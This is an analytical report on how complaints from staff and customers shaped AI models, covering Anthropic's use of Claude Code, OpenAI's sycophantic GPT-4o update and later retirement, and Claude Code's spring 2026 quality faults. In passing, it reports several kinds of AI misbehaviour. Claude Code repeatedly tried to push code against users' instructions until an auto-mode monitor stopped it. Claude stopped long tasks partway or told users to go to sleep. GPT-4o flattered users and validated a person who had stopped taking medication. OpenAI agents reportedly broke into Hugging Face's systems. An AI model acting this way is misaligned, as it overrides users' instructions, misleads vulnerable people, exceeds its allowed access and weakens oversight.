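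Wu did describe complaints about Claude Code's behaviour, such as telling users it was time to go to sleep, or finishing two parts of a five-part task and asking whether to continue. Her team ranks such complaints and builds a repeatable test, called an evaluation, for each in turn. A test is more useful than a single repair because it can also catch the fault in later models. Wu was talking about users in general, so these complaints may have come from customers rather than staff.

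Stopping halfway irritates a user who has already asked for all five parts, but it also gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has gone wrong. If Anthropic responded to the complaint by training the habit away too thoroughly, Claude might carry on when it ought to check. People who hand over long tasks probably complain more about unnecessary pauses than about missing ones, because they notice every unnecessary pause.

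### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The fullest account of how Anthropic's employees use Claude is the company's own study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August of that year.

| Measure | Earlier figure | August 2025 | Basis |
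|---|---|---|---|
| Share of daily work in which staff used Claude | 28%, a year before | 59% | Staff estimates |
| Productivity gain from using Claude | 20%, a year before | 50% | Staff estimates |
| Longest run of actions without human input, on average | 9.8, in February | 21.2 | Transcripts |
| Human messages in a session, on average | 6.2, in February | 4.1 | Transcripts |

Staff also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Most still supervised Claude closely, and more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work.

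The productivity estimates need the most caution. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that experienced developers working on code they knew well overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic pointed out that its engineers tended not to give Claude the kinds of tasks that had gone badly in METR's study. It also reported that its engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day when the company adopted Claude Code. That figure doesn't depend on anyone's impressions, but the increase may partly reflect smaller pull requests.

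The way Anthropic found its respondents may have favoured enthusiasts. It got 68 responses by posting in Slack channels and 64 by messaging 207 people on 20 teams, and it interviewed the first 53 who replied. Respondents were not anonymous, since Anthropic asked for their name in the first question of its *Claude at Work Survey* and for their team in a later one. Anthropic acknowledged that people with strong opinions may have been more likely to respond, and that employees may have exaggerated Claude's benefits.

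They still criticised it. Some spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, because they had to clean up or make sense of its code. Others worried that their skills were fading, that junior colleagues no longer came to them with questions, or that they were working themselves out of a job. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's employees will say unwelcome things under their own names, at least when the company asks.

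But the published criticisms are about Claude's capability and its effect on people's careers, not flattery or false claims of finished work. The closest is a security engineer's complaint about Claude's judgement, which described one of its proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior engineer might suggest. The study was about productivity and working life, so it may not have prompted people to mention dishonesty.

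### Why an employee's complaint may count for more

An employee's complaint can contain more diagnostic information than almost any customer's, because the employee can draw on internal logs and unreleased code. Cherny's shortcut shows how quickly a user who knows the code can act, although he was adding a missing convenience and had written much of the product himself.

Some employees who complain also know how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic's transcripts show that the pre-training team used Claude Code mainly to build new features, often to run extra experiments. The post-training team, which shapes the model after pre-training, used it too. So the people best placed to correct Claude's behaviour see it at work. It is unclear whether they notice a fault in their own training more readily than an outsider would, since they may have become used to it.

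Wu clearly benefited from being close to the builders, since she could write to Cherny directly. But her success was unusual, and nobody has published the stories of employees whose messages went unanswered. A less well-connected engineer might have been limited to the channel, which received 96 posts a day.

Employees may also care more than most customers about how Claude affects other people, and Hirschman counted such concern as a reason to stay and complain. A company that presents itself as concerned with safety probably attracts such people. One engineer in Anthropic's study worried less about losing skills than about no longer being able to supervise AI safely. This is one person's concern about their own work, so the broader claim is plausible but not demonstrated. Employees who sign an open letter against their company's military contracts, as Google's staff did, are objecting to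 policy rather than complaining about the model.

### Why it may count for less

People who love a product are more likely to apply for a job making it. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, told Willison that he tried the tool after a friend's recommendation and thought, "I need to work at Anthropic now." This selection can affect which faults employees notice as well as what they say about them, but a few enthusiastic recruits don't show how strong the effect is.

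There is better evidence that Anthropic's staff work around Claude's faults. In the company's study, engineers said they gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, self-contained or not very important, and kept difficult design work for themselves. Some didn't use it for tasks that would take less than ten minutes, or when explaining their team's code would take longer than writing the change. These habits are sensible, but they also keep engineers from running into Claude's faults.

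Suppose an experienced engineer has 100 tasks and gives Claude only the 60 that suit it. If 2% of those go wrong, the engineer sees about one fault. A newcomer gives the same model all 100 tasks. If a quarter of the 40 unsuitable ones also go wrong, the newcomer sees about 11 faults. These invented figures show how a skilled workforce could make few complaints about a model that its customers find unreliable.

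Skill can also help staff find faults. Cherny told Every that models all seem much alike until someone gives them a hard enough task. Anthropic's staff were giving Claude harder tasks, as the average complexity of their Claude Code sessions rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale in six months. They may therefore be good at finding faults that appear only in long, difficult work but tend to miss those that a beginner would meet on the first day.

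Staff may also become less able to recognise faults, and therefore to report them. Several people in the study feared losing the coding skills they needed to check Claude's work, a problem Anthropic called the "paradox of supervision".

Safeguards can also hide misbehaviour. Wu said almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode, in which a second model judges each action that Claude would otherwise need to ask permission for. Shihipar said that if a user tells Claude not to push code (send it to a shared repository) and Claude tries to anyway, auto mode can stop it. He said this happened to him "a lot", and attributed it to Claude being "very helpful and proactive".

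The employee here described a model repeatedly trying to go beyond its instructions, which a developer would want to hear about, but he presented it as evidence that the safeguard works. He was speaking at a public event and may well have been blunter in the office. Still, once auto mode catches such an attempt, the user loses very little and has less reason to complain. The developer would have to count the blocked attempts to see how often the model was at fault.

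Claude Code was free to staff in 2025, when Wu put the average cost to an active user at about $6 a day. Cherny said that some people at Anthropic ran up thousands of dollars a day by automating work with it. A customer pays each time Claude retries a command that will never succeed, while an employee may be working on something else and not notice. Free use probably makes staff worse judges of waste and price, but there is no obvious reason it would make them more tolerant of being lied to.

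Employees who own shares in the company lose money if a fault drives customers away, which gives them a reason to report the fault internally but also to keep it out of the newspapers. Shares might therefore affect where employees complain more than whether they do. This is speculation, since there seems to be no published comparison of complaints from employees with and without shares.

Anthropic's employees also differ from most of its customers in what they do with Claude. The employees it surveyed were engineers and researchers, and 55% of them used Claude daily to debug code, so they are unlikely to encounter faults that appear mainly in personal conversations. Even programmers outside the company may encounter different faults from those the staff see, as Claude Code's customers did in spring 2026.

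### When speaking up seems dangerous or pointless

An employee may notice a fault, understand it and still say nothing. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) proposes a theory, based on earlier research with no new data, of how this becomes normal throughout a workplace. According to this theory, senior managers dislike criticism, especially from below, and often assume that employees are self-interested and that disagreement is unhealthy. They therefore ask for little feedback and react badly when they get it.

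Employees compare notes and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or futile. Morrison and Milliken explain in *Sounds of Silence* that this conclusion may be exaggerated. If someone criticises a decision and then happens to miss a promotion, office gossip can make the coincidence look like punishment. Managers may mistake employees' silence for agreement.

The theory predicts that beliefs about speaking up spread most easily among similar people who depend on one another's work and stay for a long time. Anthropic's engineers probably meet the first two conditions, but the company has been growing fast, so many of them may be new. The same closeness could also spread the belief that complaints are welcome, if employees see colleagues post in the feedback channel and get results. Much of Anthropic's internal discussion takes place in Slack channels open to all staff, where a complaint can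 quickly attract support but everyone can see who made it.

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 people who worked full-time in fields such as consulting and finance while studying for a business degree. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise a concern they thought important. The interviewees gave fears and doubts as reasons for staying silent, and many gave more than one.

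| Reason for saying nothing | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Colleagues would see them as a troublemaker or complainer | 30% |
| It would damage a relationship they relied on | 27.5% |
| It would make no difference | 25% |
| They might lose a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| It would upset or harm someone else | 20% |

The interviewees volunteered after hearing what the study was about, so the share who had kept quiet, 85%, may not be typical. Their reasons for keeping quiet are more informative than that figure. More people worried about their reputation and relationships than about punishment, so a promise not to punish critics would leave much of the problem unsolved.

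Milliken and colleagues also found that willingness to speak up depended on the subject. Most of those who could raise only certain issues were comfortable discussing particular tasks or projects, but not wider problems in the organisation. The subject people most often avoided, mentioned by 37.5%, was the performance of a colleague or boss. Reporting that Claude misleads people could therefore be harder than reporting a task-level problem such as a broken button, because it may sound like a judgement on the colleagues who trained it. However, Anthropic also employs people to look for such behaviour, and finding it is a success in their work.

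Managers' behaviour seems to have some effect on whether staff speak up. In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and other staff at a restaurant chain about their general manager and how often they spoke up with suggestions or concerns. They then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Staff spoke up more when they thought their manager was open to ideas, largely because they felt safe doing so.

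The effects were modest. According to *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, Psych Safety's summary of the paper, managers' behaviour accounted for an extra 6% of the variation in how much survey respondents spoke up. Among the shift managers, it accounted for 2% after allowing for how much they had spoken up before. The survey relied on respondents' descriptions of themselves, and those who already liked speaking up may have rated their manager more favourably.

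Detert and Burris suspected that leaders' openness matters more where employees can't easily leave, unlike cooks, who can find similar work nearby. Anthropic's engineers can't easily stop using Claude, but they have at least as many job options as a cook. The link between leaders' behaviour and speaking up was also strongest among the best performers. If the same is true of engineers, a dismissive reply may silence the people whose reports would be most useful.

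Employees who give a lot of feedback may still hold a lot back. UNC Executive Development's *Employees Have a Voice* describes research that found only a very weak correlation between how much people speak up and how much they withhold. People speak up when they think it will change something, but withhold what they think will harm them to say. An engineer at Anthropic could post ten bug reports a week because the team fixes bugs quickly, and never mention a doubt about a colleague's work on Claude's honesty.

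Counting posts can't reveal that doubt. Anthropic recommended collecting data anonymously in future studies of its staff. It could use an anonymous survey to ask them which faults they had noticed in the past month but not reported, and why. It could then search its transcripts for the same kinds of faults to find out how many nobody had noticed.

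## GPT-4o: testers overruled, subscribers heeded

In April 2025, some of OpenAI's staff noticed a fault in the behaviour of an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model since May 2024, and raised it before most customers had the update. OpenAI released the update anyway because customers in a trial had liked it. Within days, other customers complained so loudly that the company withdrew it. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether in August, customers complained again and asked for it back.

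The fault was sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. Flattery is its most obvious form. OpenAI's main account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), lists others, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

### How users' ratings entered the training

OpenAI shapes a model's manner mostly in the later stages of training, when the model learns first from examples of good answers and then, in reinforcement learning, from scores for its own answers. Each score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, is safe, and fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

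For the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI came to believe that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give the honest answer 0.6 and the flattering one 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w. The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Suppose w starts at 0 and three changes each add 0.15 to it. Any two of them leave the honest answer ahead, but all three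 raise w to 0.45, and the flattering answer then scores higher.

A thumbs-up is a form of voice that takes very little effort and has almost no diagnostic content, since it can mean that an answer was right or only that it was pleasant. But it was used directly in training the model, without anyone having to read it, believe it or decide to act on it, whereas a tester who objected to the model had to persuade a manager.

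### Four checks, and one that disagreed

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks on each update before release. The table combines OpenAI's own account with *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Check | What it involves | Result for the April update |
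|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good, but none used for release decisions tracked sycophancy |
| Spot checks, or "vibe checks" | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Tests of whether it helps malicious users, and of its answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of the candidate versions |
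| A/B tests | A small number of users get the new version, and OpenAI compares their ratings and usage with other users' | Users preferred it and came back more often |

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A version that had learned to flatter users into a thumbs-up would do well because of that flattery.

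The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mainly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, mostly to track its overall progress, and seldom held a model back over the results.

According to OpenAI, none of the testers explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and others said only that the behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the update's good test results and decided to release it, which it later called "the wrong call".

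Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a clearer objection to the version, which staff knew as HH. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but never recorded it as a finding of the formal tests. OpenAI needed to give testers a way to make their objection precise if it was vague, or more power to stop a release if it was already precise.

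A test for sycophancy would have helped in either case by giving the testers a number to weigh against the A/B results. Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but had not yet made their work part of its release process.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was putting automated tests and A/B tests ahead of testers' vibe checks. That is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI has not published how often testers thought a version felt wrong when it turned out to be fine. If they say this about every second version, managers have some excuse for discounting it, as President Johnson discounted his official dissenter.

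Earlier departures may also have weakened the objectors' position. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by former US government technologists, notes that OpenAI dissolved one of its main safety teams in May 2024 and that nearly half of the company's researchers working on the safety of very advanced AI reportedly left in the following months. Hirschman would have expected the people who cared most to leave first. But these researchers mostly worked on other problems, and the team that judged ChatGPT's tone remained and did object.

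### Why lost subscriptions can't explain the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Most customers had therefore had the update for only two or three days when OpenAI decided against it. Only about a tenth of monthly subscriptions come up for renewal in any three days, so most subscribers who had decided to leave would not yet have reached their next payment date. OpenAI could have counted cancellations immediately, but a weekend's figures would hardly have been enough to distinguish a real rise from ordinary variation. Cancellation figures also exclude free users.

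Usage figures might even have favoured the update, since trial users had returned more often. OpenAI said it had monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, but it did not mention cancellations.

People gave their feedback publicly, posting screenshots of ChatGPT praising ideas they had made as bad as possible. It told one user that a café selling soggy cereal "has potential", and another that a deliberately disgusting product was genius, an example Willison especially liked. Georgetown Law's brief cites a more alarming reply, in which ChatGPT said it was proud of someone who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

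OpenAI could learn far more about the problem from these complaints than from a cancellation, and arguably more than from the testers' remarks. A screenshot showed the user's prompt and the model's answer, so anyone at OpenAI could try the same prompt. The complaints also brought bad publicity. AI experts and former executives joined in, according to VentureBeat (2025), and OpenAI's own engineers acknowledged the problem. The testers' earlier objections may have made it easier for managers to believe the customers, though this does not appear in any published account.

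Oddly, customers in the trial liked an update that other customers hated. One explanation is that flattery is pleasant at first but becomes tiresome with repetition. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Another explanation is that the people who complained were unusual. An A/B test measures the average user's response, and that user may never post about ChatGPT. Flattery is also easier to recognise in a screenshot of someone else's conversation than in one's own.

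Measuring satisfaction over a longer period would help only if people who keep coming back are benefiting. OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or unhappy people may have turned to it more, so frequent return can be a bad sign in either case.

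### What the complaints left in place

The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. It dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not want to lose its improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. GG remained the default, and GPT-5, a less flattering model, did not replace GPT-4o until August.

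In the game between user and developer, complaints about HH were a very large nuisance to the developer for a few days. GG's flattery was too mild to produce a flood of absurd screenshots, and removing it would have meant giving up capabilities that customers valued. The public complaints led the developer to remove the conspicuous flattery, but the milder flattery remained.

The people GG harmed were often the least likely to complain. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. The emails praised ChatGPT, but they were among the first signs that something was wrong. Altman forwarded them to colleagues and asked them to investigate. OpenAI was not then searching conversations for signs of distress, so it couldn't see how common such exchanges were.

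The safety researchers who had worked on the MIT study also suggested a partial remedy, which was to prompt people in very long sessions to take a break. But they weren't sure how hard to press the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI adopted the idea only months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected. The employees' doubts about being heard seem to have weakened their complaint before anyone rejected it.

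### GPT-4o withdrawn, then restored

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) pointed out in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that doing both at once gave customers no time to adjust. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the aim was to simplify the product, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI pulling GPT-4o from ChatGPT felt like a free hit*.

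Customers protested on Reddit and X that GPT-5 was cold and harsh, and Fortune (2025) noted that they complained more about its personality than about bugs. On 8 August, Altman announced that subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, could keep using GPT-4o. OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to offer it, he wrote in a post that Willison reproduced. Turley later told The Verge that failing to keep the model available "was a miss" (Heath, 2025, *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash*).

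OpenAI gave way in about a day, again too soon to have lost much revenue. This time people did talk of leaving, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that some had left. No public figures show how many. A week after the launch, Altman told The Verge, as relayed by OODA Loop, that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day. But that count includes everyone who uses ChatGPT, so it could rise while some of the most devoted subscribers cancelled.

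The threat to cancel became more credible once the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August. Before then, subscribers who left ChatGPT would also have lost the GPT-4o they used there. After the removal, those who had been paying mainly for GPT-4o gave up little by cancelling.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Free users could complain just as loudly, but they had no subscriptions to cancel. The airlines in Gans and colleagues' study also favoured their more valuable customers, though much less strongly.

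*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% made demands about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what committed protesters thought but are weak evidence of what ordinary subscribers thought.

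Lai used Hirschman's terms to explain why few of these people wrote about moving to another chatbot. They thought of their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o and couldn't rebuild it elsewhere. Unable to exit, they turned to voice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a larger study by the independent researcher Yiwen Wu (2026), seems consistent with this. Only 2.3% of its 57,419 usable #keep4o posts from August 2025 to March 2026 were mainly about alternatives to the model.

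Both studies probably understate exit, because people who had happily switched to another chatbot had little reason to keep posting under a hashtag used to ask OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some users also tried to build their own versions of the model before its retirement. Wu's categories need some caution, since an AI model sorted the posts and its accuracy has been only partly checked.

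### The case for GPT-4o and the case against it

The people who wanted GPT-4o back had reasons worth considering. Some had spent months learning how to get good creative work from it, and found GPT-5 less imaginative. Others said GPT-4o had comforted them when nobody else did. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. He also credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents.

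Many also objected to how OpenAI made the decision. They were adults who had chosen a product, and the company replaced it overnight with one it thought was better for them. Even someone who considers such attachments unhealthy might agree that ending them without warning is dangerous.

The case against the model rests on reports of harm to other users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. By February 2026, a California judge had decided to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm.

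These counts can't show how much more dangerous GPT-4o was than other models, because it was the default for hundreds of millions of people and would appear in most cases even if every chatbot carried the same risk. Direct comparisons are better evidence. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, though GPT-5 still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

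The same behavior may have caused both the benefits and the harm. A model that readily agrees with people and mirrors their feelings can comfort someone lonely and encourage someone losing touch with reality. Estrella's experience and the lawsuits are therefore compatible, and neither shows how many people the model helped or harmed.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a preprint on the safety of successive GPT models, relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its removal. If so, the protests were partly a symptom of this flaw in the model. The argument is hard to answer because any objection counts as further evidence against the person making it. It also doesn't explain protests from people who simply missed a good writing tool.

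### Why OpenAI didn't give way a second time

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to paying users for another six months but limited what it did. In September, Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to a different model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. This annoyed people who had chosen GPT-4o for those conversations. In about a fifth of the posts with specific demands in Wu's study, users asked OpenAI to stop or reverse such interventions.

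OpenAI also faced pressure from customers who didn't protest. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all staff, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure so far and that the safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. People who quietly used ChatGPT less may have given OpenAI a stronger reason to restore some of the old warmth than those who wrote petitions.

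Altman said that month that the company would keep GPT-4o for paying adults. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It added that feedback from people who liked the model had shaped the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which gave users more control over warmth and enthusiasm.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI appears to have counted all users, though only paying users had the option. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. ChatGPT has so many users that even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people.

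The second protest was larger than the first. Wu found that posts peaked around the retirement in February, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions. OpenAI retired the model on schedule anyway. Since the smaller protest had achieved more, the volume of complaint can't explain both results.

OpenAI probably had less to lose in February than in August. In August, it had just taken the default model away from everyone and could not know how many subscribers would cancel. By February, it knew that few people used GPT-4o, and most of them would have two weeks to switch to a warmer replacement than GPT-5 had been. If 500,000 subscribers had all cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost $10 million a month, but most of them probably would not have cancelled.

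Keeping the model had also become riskier. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Publicly, OpenAI cited the low usage and the improved replacements. Staff concerns about safety may have prevailed once they no longer conflicted much with revenue, although the lawsuits would also have pushed executives to retire the model.

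### Whether the insiders just had different tastes

Some insiders disliked what these customers loved. Wu records that Roon, the pseudonym of a member of OpenAI's technical staff, wrote in November 2025 that GPT-4o was "an insufficiently aligned model" and that he hoped it would die soon. If OpenAI had followed only the ratings, the return visits and the protests in August, it would have kept or strengthened the behaviour that its testers had objected to in April.

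A defender of GPT-4o could reply that this was a difference of taste, since engineers may like a brisk assistant and other people may like one that asks how they are. *Sam Altman, over bread rolls, explores life after GPT-5* reports Turley as saying that he used ChatGPT's "robot" personality himself but that many people did not want it. On this view, the testers were imposing their own preference, and the customers were right to resist.

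The reply is fair about tone. It is reasonable to want a friendly assistant, and OpenAI sensibly responded by letting people choose a personality. Model Behavior is very unlikely to have been hostile to warmth, since it had spent years making ChatGPT sound less like a cautious robot and more like a warm friend. It complained that HH's validation had become excessive.

Whether an answer is true is not a matter of taste. A bad business plan is still bad if the person who wrote it enjoys praise, and someone who follows the advice may lose their savings. Outsiders can check for this kind of fault by showing the same plan to a warm version and a cool version and seeing whether the verdict changes. Customers who are content with a warm assistant that still tells them the plan is bad wanted warmth, but those who go back to the one that calls it brilliant are rewarding the fault.

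What customers want in the moment may also differ from what they would want on reflection. Flattery usually works only on people who believe it, and many who recognised it in April were disgusted. That gives insiders some reason to resist a popular demand, but it doesn't make them reliable judges. Some of the April testers were mainly worried about style, and in spring 2026 Claude Code's customers were right about faults that staff had not seen.

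### The promise to block a release over behaviour

After the April rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as possible reasons to block a release. It committed to acting on qualitative signals, such as the testers' judgements, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give spot checks more weight in the final decision, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early and comment on it directly.

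These promises address both versions of what went wrong. The new tests would help if the testers' objection was vague, and the right to block a release would help if it was clear but outweighed. But OpenAI still judged its own compliance. Three months later, Georgetown Law reported in a brief that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

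No published account from 2026 shows OpenAI holding back a model because testers thought it felt wrong while users in a trial liked it. The company delayed a model called Astra that August, but Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) placed the delay alongside incidents such as OpenAI's agents breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A break-in is a far more concrete warning than a tester's unease, and acting on it doesn't require managers to overrule customers' favourable reactions.

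The promise may still have had an effect that outsiders can't see, because OpenAI makes many candidate versions of each update and releases only one. If it had listened to Model Behavior in April 2025 and chosen a different candidate, the public would probably never have heard of HH.

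## Claude Code in spring 2026: faults that staff did not meet

OpenAI's testers disliked the GPT-4o update, and their managers overruled them. A year later, Anthropic's staff could not object to one serious fault in Claude Code because it didn't show up when they used the tool themselves.

Customers had complained since early March 2026 that Claude Code had become careless, forgetful and quick to give up. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the harness and its settings. The model itself had not changed.

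| Change | In force | What customers noticed | What happened inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March to 7 April | Claude seemed less intelligent | Tests showed a small loss of quality, which Anthropic accepted |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and used up allowances quickly | Other changes hid the bug from staff |
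| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Claude wrote worse code | Weeks of internal testing raised no alarm |

The changes affected different people at different times, so the complaints didn't point to a single cause. A customer who resumed an old session on 1 April could run into two of the faults at once, while a colleague who had manually raised the reasoning level and always started a new session would have run into neither.

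### Less reasoning by default

Claude can reason through a problem before it answers, in text that the user mostly doesn't see. More reasoning usually gives a better answer but takes more time and tokens. Claude Code's effort setting controls how much Claude reasons, and in February Anthropic set it to high for a new model, Opus 4.6. Some users then complained that Claude thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

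Anthropic found in its own tests that medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks. It made medium the default on 4 March and told users in a dialog box. Anthropic knew about the loss of quality before any customer did and judged it worth the gain in speed, so another complaint from staff would have added little.

A small average loss can be a large one for some customers. Suppose 90 tasks in 100 are easy and Claude does them equally well at either setting, but its success rate on the ten hard ones falls from 70% to 50%. The overall success rate drops by only two points, but the failure rate for a customer who has only hard tasks rises from 30% to 50%.

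Cherny, posting as bcherny on the programmers' forum Hacker News, defended medium effort as a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic had added notices and a selector to make the setting easier to find, and most users stayed on medium, which is weak evidence that they liked it. One person who replied to Cherny had not known about the change until the quality of Claude's work dropped sharply, and had lost perhaps a day repairing the damage. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that some paying users of Claude's desktop app could not change the default.

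Anthropic lowered the effort setting in March in response to customers who disliked waiting, then returned it to high on 7 April after other customers objected to bad code. The company's tests had not shown how strongly customers would feel about the bad code. More than two weeks later, in its account of the three faults, Anthropic called the March decision "the wrong tradeoff".

### A bug that discarded earlier reasoning

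Claude doesn't remember a conversation between messages, so Claude Code sends it the whole conversation each time, including Claude's earlier reasoning. To save work, Anthropic temporarily stores a processed copy in a cache. If the user takes a long break, the copy expires and the whole conversation has to be processed again with the next message. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays Cherny's extreme example of a 900,000-token session, in which one message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance.

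On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions that users resumed after more than an hour. It was meant to drop the old reasoning once, to reduce reprocessing. Because of a bug, it dropped reasoning with every message for the rest of the session and kept only the latest piece.

Whenever the user sent a message, Claude lost all but its latest reasoning. It could still see the changes it had made to the code but not why it had made them, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. If the message arrived in the middle of a task, Claude lost the reasoning for that task too. The deletions also kept making the cached copy useless, so a change meant to save customers money probably cost them more. Anthropic believes this is why some customers used up their allowances so fast.

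Several things hid the bug from staff. An unrelated message-queuing experiment on Anthropic's internal servers made it hard to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. The bug also occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff all failed to catch it, and engineers then took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

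Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but they were ordinary for Willison (2026). In a note also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, he wrote that he had 11 of them open and thought he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones. If other heavy users work the same way, the bug fell hardest on people who could describe it well. Anthropic's own feedback channel was busy, but staff could not use it to report a bug they hadn't seen.

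### A length limit that staff probably had too

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to be wordy, so it uses more tokens. Anthropic therefore added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. The company had tested the line internally for several weeks and had seen no drop in its evaluation scores.

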